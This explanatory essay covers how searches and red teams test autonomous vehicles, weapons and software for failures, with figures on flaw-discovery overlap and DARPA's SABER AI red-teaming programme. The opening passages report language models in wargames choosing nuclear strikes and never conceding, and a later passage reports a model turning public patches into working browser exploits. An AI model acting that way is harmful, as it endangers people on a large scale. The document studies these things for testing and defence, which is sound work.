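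Payne's simulation also varied two conditions that a search could control. Some games set a deadline for the end of the crisis, and GPT-5.2's median peak was 900 in those games, compared with 175 in open-ended ones. The simulator occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Twice this turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but no model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions in 21 games.

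In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) saw much calmer play in a different set-up, where two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute and the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers suspect that the objective matters more than the model's disposition, but they ran each case only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves.

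Single decisions are easier to repeat many times. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

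If each decision in a crisis had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, the chance of at least one in ten decisions would be 57%. At 23% per decision, it would be 93%. Real decisions in a crisis depend on each other, so these figures only indicate the scale. The models were also inconsistent: when Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. A language model therefore has no single gain, and a tester who uses one as Red has to run each incident many times.

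### What an invented opponent can establish

One objection is that the search reveals more about the tester's imagination than about the risk of war, because anyone can make Blue look dangerous by inventing a Red that is aggressive enough. League and Dawson's results changed after Red was given a new instruction, which shows how much can depend on one choice by the tester. A real opponent's wartime settings may also be secret, so even good intelligence about its peacetime behaviour could be misleading.

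A search can map which opponents would be dangerous to meet, even though the objection is right that it can't show a war is likely. In the gain model, Blue escalates with any Red whose gain is above 1.25. This threshold follows from Blue's own gain of 0.8, which the tester can measure. Intelligence analysts can then judge whether a real opponent's gain might be above the threshold, which is easier than predicting its exact behavior. If designers lower Blue's gain to 0.5, the threshold rises to 2, but Blue also responds more weakly to a real attack.

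Matlin (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models in *Position*. Matlin argues that open-ended wargames can serve as stress tests that expose failures, but that nobody should use them for planning or doctrine without a separate safety case that others can audit. Matlin also lists the danger of escalation through adjudication, in which the program that decides what each move achieves causes the escalation. A tester can check for this by replaying the same moves with a different adjudicator.

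The map covers only the families searched, but it can show that a repair works for one family and fails for another. Lowering Blue's gain from 0.8 to 0.5 against the Red that remembers all past harm slows the growth from 24% per round trip to 15% but doesn't stop it. A rule that Blue ignores any move smaller than 10 would end that exchange at Red's first reply, which has size 3.

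## What a search that finds nothing shows

Adaptive stress testing found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft ACAS X encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable in those encounters or the search had missed one. Random sampling that finds no failure is more informative. After 10,000 random runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000, if the disturbance model is right. A search gives no such limit, because it chooses its runs instead of drawing them at random from the model.

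### When a clean result is evidence

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a weakness that was there, which requires a simulator that reproduces the weakness. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving program called Autoware Mini against a slower car that cuts into its lane. Six searches in a fast, simplified simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that a detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures each. The fast simulator gave the program the exact positions of other vehicles, so it could not reveal mistakes in detecting them.

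A search can find a failure only if the disturbances it is permitted to make include whatever triggers that failure. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road. The search could change when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. But the pedestrian always moved in a straight line at 1 metre per second, so the search could not have found any tendency of the car to hit people who run.

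A search can find only the failures that its failure measure counts. In the same team's track test, a real car hit a pedestrian dummy, yet the smallest recorded distance was 2.06 metres because the team measured from the centre of the car, 2.1 metres behind the front bumper. The crash counted as a failure because the limit was 2.5 metres, but it would have counted as a pass with a limit of 2 metres.

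The search also needs enough computing time. In a test of emergency braking, Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures from all their methods into groups of similar ones. In three hours, searches that used only the detailed simulator covered 60% of the groups, while a faster method covered 94%. A tester with only the first set of results would have had no sign of the missing groups.

### Why a hit rate is not a failure probability

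AST steered 18 of 100 encounters to an NMAC, but that number depended on the search as well as on ACAS X. An encounter counted as a hit if even one of its 2,000 runs ended in an NMAC, whether that would happen once in a thousand random runs or once in a billion. With 20,000 runs per encounter, the search might well have found more than 18 hits, although the aircraft would have been no more dangerous. Lee and colleagues also drew the starting conditions from a distribution that favoured encounters likely to lead to an NMAC.

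Importance weighting can turn a biased hit rate into a probability. Take the drone that fails in about one random run in 213, when three gusts add up to at least 4.5. Suppose the tester adds 1.5, the size of each gust in the most probable failure, to every random gust. The average total is now 4.5, so half the runs fail. Each failure then gets the weight

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = e^{\,3.375-1.5S},$$

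where $p$ is the ordinary probability density of the gusts, $q$ is their density after the shift, and $S$ is their total. A failure with a total of 4.5 has a weight of 0.034, and one with a total of 6 has a weight of 0.0036. The average weight of a failure is about 1/107. Since half the runs fail, the estimate is half of that, or 1 in 213, which is correct. Getting within about 10% takes around 300 runs, compared with about 21,000 for random sampling.

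This works only if the tester can trust the disturbance model. If the standard deviation of real gusts is 1.1 instead of 1, the drone fails about once in 110 runs, nearly twice as often as the estimate, and the 300 runs would not reveal the error. Lipkis and Agogino suggest using the same weighting afterwards to analyse hypothetical changes to the environment model, which would at least show how sensitive the estimate is to those changes, but they did not try it.

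The estimate can also miss entire kinds of failure. If the drone also failed when the gusts added up to −4.5 or less, the true rate would be 1 in 107. Runs shifted towards positive gusts would almost never produce these failures, so the estimate would stay near 1 in 213. Lipkis and Agogino therefore mention adding ordinary random runs, which give an upper limit on the failure probability even if none of them fails.

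### Simulators that give different answers

Not every simulator is as repeatable as AST's tree search requires. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, varied significantly even from identical starts. Collisions and heavy computer load were major contributors. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues later found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially *flaky*, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next.

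The system under test can cause the same problem. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of the failures a search found in Baidu's Apollo driving software were not completely reproducible, partly because Apollo itself does not always behave the same way.

Flaky tests can hide failures. If a scenario fails one time in five, a search that runs it once has an 80% chance of recording a pass, and may then move on. It would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Some researchers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with 1% to 5% of its cases. This is reasonable when building a dataset, but in a safety test it could remove the borderline scenarios that most need attention.

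Two simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving program Autoware Mini and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Most of the matches were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. When the results differed, the scenario had usually passed in the fast simulator and failed in the detailed one.

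SimFusion, the team's tool, learns from these pairs to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. It uses the fast simulator when agreement is likely and the detailed one otherwise. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search. All methods in the same table row had the same time limit.

| Test | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
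|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Changing lanes on a highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion is good at finding failures, but its passes are weak evidence of safety. The team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the braking test and 16% in the highway test. To argue that no failures remained, a tester would have to rerun all such passes in the detailed simulator.

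Even the detailed simulator may be wrong. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is based on the expectation that a test result is more reliable when two simulators agree on it. But both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as glare on a wet road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests.

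### Replaying simulated results with a real car

Fremont and colleagues compared their simulation with a real car running Apollo on a California test track. About 2% of their 1,294 simulated tests broke the 2.5-metre limit. They chose seven tests and ran them 23 times in total on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
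| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to tests that failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by other safe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Both simulated failures happened again on the track, though not on every run. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

The one run that passed in simulation but was unsafe on the track matters more for judging a search that finds nothing. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. With one unsafe run in 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, which is too wide a range to be useful. Results also varied between repeats, with the smallest distance ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five runs of one test.

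Evidence like this takes a lot of labor to gather. Setting up the equipment took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half day. As a less laborious check, *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) proposes looking for recordings of real driving that match a simulated failure and testing the system on those.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, and only eight reported pass/fail rates or how often the automated system disengaged. Practitioners want better evidence, and in a survey by Song and colleagues, engineers at a car company rated the question of how to validate simulators 4.2 out of 5, the third-highest of 12 questions.

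Real trials can also reveal defects in the simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared stunt driving in simulation with stunt driving in a real vehicle and found that the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were physically inconsistent with each other. Neither the simulated nor the real data alone would have shown this defect.

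### Planting known faults

A tester can estimate how powerful a search is by planting known faults in the software and counting how many it finds. Suppose it finds 16 out of 20, and a real fault would be just as hard to find. A real fault then has a 20% chance of escaping. If the tester thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of one real fault, a clean search lowers that to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5}\approx 17\%.$$

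| Planted faults found | Chance that the real fault is there after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 41% |
| 16 of 20 | 17% |
| 19 of 20 | 5% |

Even if the search found all 20 planted faults, the tester could be 95% confident only that it finds at least 86% of similar faults. Finding planted faults is also weak evidence that the simulator is realistic. If the simulator does not model glare, a search might find every planted software bug and still miss a failure that glare causes.

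In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted 20 faults in the software of a simple simulated car, then compared random tests with tests spread across 216 kinds of situation. The car had so many faults of its own that about a third of runs included an accident even with no planted faults. They could use only seven of the planted faults, all relatively easy to trigger, and both methods found all seven.

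We can learn little about either method from that result. Hawkins and Alexander counted a planted fault as found if its code ran and an accident happened in the same run, even if something else caused the accident. Each method tried each fault on roughly 200 road maps, so at that rate of background accidents, even a harmless fault would almost certainly have been counted as found if its code ran often enough. A tester can avoid this by rerunning each accident with the fault switched off, and counting the fault only if the accident no longer happens.

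### Patching against the same search

Engineers usually repair the failures that a search finds and then run the search again. After several rounds it may find nothing, but by then they have fitted the software to the search. Suppose the software has 50 faults and the search can find 30 of them. Once engineers repair those 30, the search finds nothing, though 20 faults remain. Testing the search on planted faults would not reveal the problem. It might still find 60% of the planted faults, but it would find none of the 20 real ones, because the earlier repairs removed every original fault it could detect.

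AST may make this worse, because its best results can all be minor variations of one failure. Engineers who repair only the failures they see might block those variations and leave the underlying weakness. Direct studies of repeatedly patching vehicles against a single search are hard to find, but the Go program KataGo illustrates the danger. After repairs, it kept losing to new variations of the ring attack.

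Machine-learning researchers deal with a similar problem by keeping some test data out of training. A tester can likewise reserve a different search method, simulator or set of starting conditions until the engineers have finished their repairs. If the reserved search finds a failure and the engineers repair it, the next version needs a new reserved search, because they have used the old one to improve the software.

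## Whether a tester's search finds what an enemy would find

Testing with a reserved search method can show that engineers have merely fitted their software to the first one. An enemy's search is one more method, and nobody on the tester's side has seen it. An engineer who wants to rely on testing anyway could argue as follows:

1. The tester can try every move the enemy can.
2. The tester knows at least as much about the system as the enemy does.
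3. The tester searches at least as hard.
4. Engineers fix each weakness the tester finds before the enemy can use it.

The enemy should therefore find nothing that still works.

This conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a tester and an enemy can search equally hard and find different weaknesses. Suppose the tester finds a share $t$ of a system's weaknesses and engineers fix them all. If the enemy's independent search would have found $m$ of the original weaknesses, the chance that at least one of those $m$ remains is $1-t^m$.

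| Share the tester finds | Enemy finds 1 | Enemy finds 5 | Enemy finds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 86% | 14% | 53% | 78% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The formula treats all weaknesses as equally hard to find. In practice some are easy for both sides to find, so the two searches overlap more and the enemy does worse than the table suggests. Software security has the best evidence on the size of that overlap, because attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same programs.

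### What each side has

| | Tester | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Source code (unless a supplier withholds it), design documents, the engineers | What it can observe, steal or capture |
| Attempts | Millions of simulated runs, with a reset after each | Far fewer on the real system, with no resets |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A little computing time | Perhaps people and equipment, and the attempt may give the method away |
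| Conditions | A simulator and a few trials | The real system, with real weather and operators |
| Timing | Mostly before fielding | After fielding, for as long as the system is in service |
| Goal | Find every weakness that matters | Find one that works |

### Trying every move

One objection to the first premise is that an enemy may use something the simulator doesn't contain. A tester can reply that the simulator only has to include the effect on the system. A vehicle's software receives sensor readings and messages, and a false position is the same input whether it came from a transmitter, a computer intrusion or a bribed mechanic. A search over everything the software can receive would therefore cover methods of attack that nobody has thought of.

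This is a good reply, but almost any system fails on some sequence of inputs. To identify the sequences an enemy has the means to produce, the tester needs a list of the enemy's resources, which the reply was supposed to make unnecessary. Some of an enemy's moves also never reach the software as inputs. For example, an enemy could cut off the supply of spare parts, or wear out the operators with false alarms until they switch the system off.

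### Knowing the system better

The tester usually knows far more about the design than an enemy does, but people can have complete access to a program for years without noticing its flaws. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in publicly readable code for three years. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) recount in *Taking Stock* that two groups then found it independently within a few days of each other.

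Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined public records for the Linux kernel, Windows and other software whose faulty code they could date. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. The timing fits the arrival of language models that can search code, though few records name the tool used to find the flaw. A weapon may stay in service long enough for an enemy to acquire search tools that did not exist when the tester approved it.

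The enemy also knows things the tester doesn't, such as its own equipment and plans. Sofia and colleagues describe the core difficulty as predicting how a component tested in benign conditions will behave when someone is trying to break it. Testers can narrow this gap with recordings from the field. But a munition that is destroyed in use or loses its radio link may send back the least information in the cases where the enemy's method worked.

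### Searching at least as hard

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, then rescaled the recorded times to estimate the effect of using more machines. Twice as many machines would find the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found in the same time would multiply the number of machines needed by a roughly constant factor, so the number of new flaws grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines.

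Their example imagines that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines. It runs 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 100 times as many machines again, 250 million in all, would then find at most about five more in a month. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with only twice Google's enlarged fleet finds even one at 15% or less. (That looks too low. Five flaws per hundredfold increase works out at 0.75 per doubling, which would make the chance about even.)

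This result supports the third premise for an enemy who uses the tester's method, since a moderate lead in computing power would help that enemy find few flaws that the tester missed. It also means that finding all the remaining flaws would take more computing power than the tester has. But the result depends on both sides using the same fuzzer, and an enemy with a different method might find some of those flaws with little computing power.

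Testers may also search less thoroughly than they could because they lack time or staff. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon must adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. In May 2026 it raised the number of approved suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. Kane and Chaudhry are writing about generative AI in general, but weapon testers also have deadlines, and an enemy can keep searching after those deadlines pass.

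Automation can make up for some of the missing effort. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, programs from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. (DARPA originally gave the total as 70 and later corrected it.) The programs patched 43 of the planted flaws and also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

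Together, the seven programs found 86% of the planted flaws, but none of them found the other nine. Planted flaws were also an imperfect guide to real ones. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that the teams had to modify their programs after the contest to look for real flaws. One team, Trail of Bits, built an entirely new system for medical devices, whose built-in software usually comes as machine code without readable source. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, but nobody knows how many they missed.

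### How often two parties find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses rare data from an attacker's side of the search. It examines more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A private group collected them between 2002 and 2016, all for flaws that had no public fix at the time. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.9% of the flaws in a typical 90-day period, about 5.8% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

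Herr and colleagues looked at more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to software makers and found that 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. For both products, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

The RAND figure is closer to what a weapon tester needs, because it compares an attacker's private collection of flaws with those known to the public. After a year, about 94% of the flaws in the collection were still not publicly known. But the figure probably understates the overlap between what attackers and defenders find. Flaws that software makers had already fixed never entered the collection, so it contained only what earlier testing had missed. Other people may also have found some of the flaws and kept them secret.

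Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap is small partly because the two sides look for different flaws and use different techniques. Fuzzing, for example, often finds different flaws than reading code does. Herr and colleagues add that an intelligence agency can combine several minor flaws into a working attack, while a less capable group has to wait for a single flaw that works by itself. A weapon tester who dismisses a weakness as minor may therefore leave an enemy one part of a larger attack.

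A small overlap could also mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case fixing a few hardly reduces the enemy's choice. Or it could mean that flaws are few and very hard to find, so each repair matters and the enemy may never find a flaw. The 2026 records fit the first explanation better. The number of newly published flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that the supply of old flaws was running out.

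Language models may be increasing the overlap between what testers and attackers find, because many people now search with similar tools. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties within six weeks reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. Attackers were trying to use it before the agreed publication date. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

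Even so, a tester can't copy an enemy's search by running a similar model once. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), models received source files containing real flaws that AI systems had discovered earlier. Together the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Four runs of one model found 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and spreading the runs over different models helped further because the models missed partly different flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at this work. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one of 18 and Kimi K2 in none of 18. Newer models would probably do better.

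Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview also tested whether defenders find the flaws that attackers use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to the model so they could search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that these firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, which could not use the model. Yet the number of the American firms' flaws that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month.

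The extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers weren't using. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but Mosk found no sign yet that the firms were finding the flaws attackers already had. The evidence covers only about six months, and attackers had probably prepared many of the exploits from that period before the firms got the model. The numbers are also so small that a moderate fall in attacks could go unnoticed.

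### Fixing weaknesses before the enemy uses them

Attackers can often prepare an attack faster than defenders can prepare a fix. In the RAND data, the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which tells software makers about flaws. The median time from report to fix in the sample was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. An attacker who found a flaw the day it was reported could have an exploit ready more than two months before the fix.

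Many flaws also stay unfixed, especially when the finder and the owner of the code are different organisations. When Google's OSS-Fuzz service ran as part of a project's normal work, developers fixed 71% of the reported flaws within 90 days. Outside maintainers who received reports in bulk fixed only 5% to 26%. The programs differed in other ways, but a test agency that sends hundreds of failures to a weapon's manufacturer could have the same problem. Some repairs also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw, and KataGo's repeated losses suggest that learned systems can be even harder to repair.

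Unlike a software company, a military can order all its units to install an update and can keep the update secret. Secrecy helps because a published fix shows attackers where to look. Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on web browsers within hours.

Updates can also introduce new weaknesses. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the stock of undiscovered flaws, $U$. If we ignore flaws that disappear when engineers rewrite or retire code, its equation becomes

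$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - \lambda U,$$

where $\eta$ is the number of new flaws per year and $\lambda$ is the rate at which searchers find each existing one. The stock settles at $\eta/\lambda$. If updates add 12 flaws a year and $\lambda$ is 2, the stock settles at six. Doubling the search effort reduces it to three, but no amount of searching reduces it to zero while updates continue.

The same model can describe a tester and an enemy searching at the same time. If both find flaws at random and the tester is nine times as fast, the enemy still finds one in ten first. With 12 new flaws a year, the enemy would be first to find 1.2 a year on average, not counting those the tester finds first but the enemy finds before engineers finish the repair.

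Freezing the software would prevent new flaws but leave known ones in place. Sofia and colleagues want certification to re-examine only the parts of a safety argument that an update affects, so that repairs reach the field sooner. This would help, but a search for failures can't always be limited to the part that changed, because a new component may cause failures only in combination with old ones.

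### How far this applies to weapons

Anyone can download Chrome and attack a private copy as often as they like, but a weapon's enemy usually has to begin with observation and wreckage. This gives the weapon's tester an advantage, which shrinks as the weapon sees more use. A drone launched 200 times a day gives the enemy about 6,000 chances a month to try something and watch the result, while a missile fired twice a year gives it almost no opportunity to learn.

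An attack on a weapon must also work outdoors, on a moving target and with imperfect information. If an enemy finds a weakness in its own simulator, the real weapon may behave differently, just as it may for the tester. By contrast, a software exploit that works on one copy of a program will usually work on any other copy of the same version.

The percentages themselves don't apply to neural networks. A software flaw is normally a mistake in particular lines of code, so it is fairly easy to tell whether two people have found the same one, but a neural network's weakness may cover a range of images. If the tester finds that a classifier mistakes lorries for radar vehicles at dusk and the enemy finds that it does so in fog, these count as one weakness only if one repair fixes both.

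Some weapons also have weaknesses so obvious that every competent enemy will try to exploit them, such as dependence on a radio link that someone could jam. The overlap for these weaknesses should be far above 12.7%, so a tester's search is a reasonable substitute for the enemy's. It is a poorer substitute when the enemy combines methods in unusual ways, because the software evidence suggests that different searchers then find different things.

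### SABER's red team

DARPA's program Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is building a human red team to look for such combinations. It tests AI systems in the settings where the military will use them. In a document of the same name, program manager Bastian (2025) told bidders the program's hypothesis that a red team with the latest techniques and tools can assess such systems more effectively than a team without them.

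The techniques include physical changes to the surroundings, electronic warfare, computer intrusion and attacks on the AI itself. According to Bastian, nobody had combined all four before, and most academic research ignored attacks that someone could physically carry out, as well as the system around the AI model. Bastian said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also interfere with the environment, sensors or data links.

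The plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise has four experiments, and the team's effectiveness is

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C},$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The program aims to raise $R$ by 20% over the first experiment by the third, and by 40% by the fourth.

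A higher $R$ doesn't always mean a more harmful attack. With equal weights, suppose $P$ is 0.8 and $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5, so that $R$ is 1.67. If the team learns to cut the vehicle's performance, $P$, to 0.5, $R$ rises to 2. $R$ also rises to 2 if $P$ stays at 0.8 and $T$ falls to 0.2, although the attack does no more damage. Faster and cheaper attacks matter to an enemy, but a commander would want to see the three numbers separately.

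SABER's design assumes that search tools can't yet do this work alone. People, including military operators, select the tools, combine them and use them against real equipment. DARPA wants to eventually have a software agent that takes a description of a system and recommends which techniques to try, but the red team would still carry out the assessment.

The program also excludes ordinary cyber and electronic attacks from its red team's scope unless they affect the AI. This is sensible, because the Pentagon already has procedures for testing against ordinary cyberattacks, but an enemy could combine ordinary attacks with attacks on the AI.

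SABER's hypothesis compares a red team that has the new tools with one that doesn't. Testing whether the people are necessary would require a third arm, in which the tools attack the same vehicle or drone without a red team.
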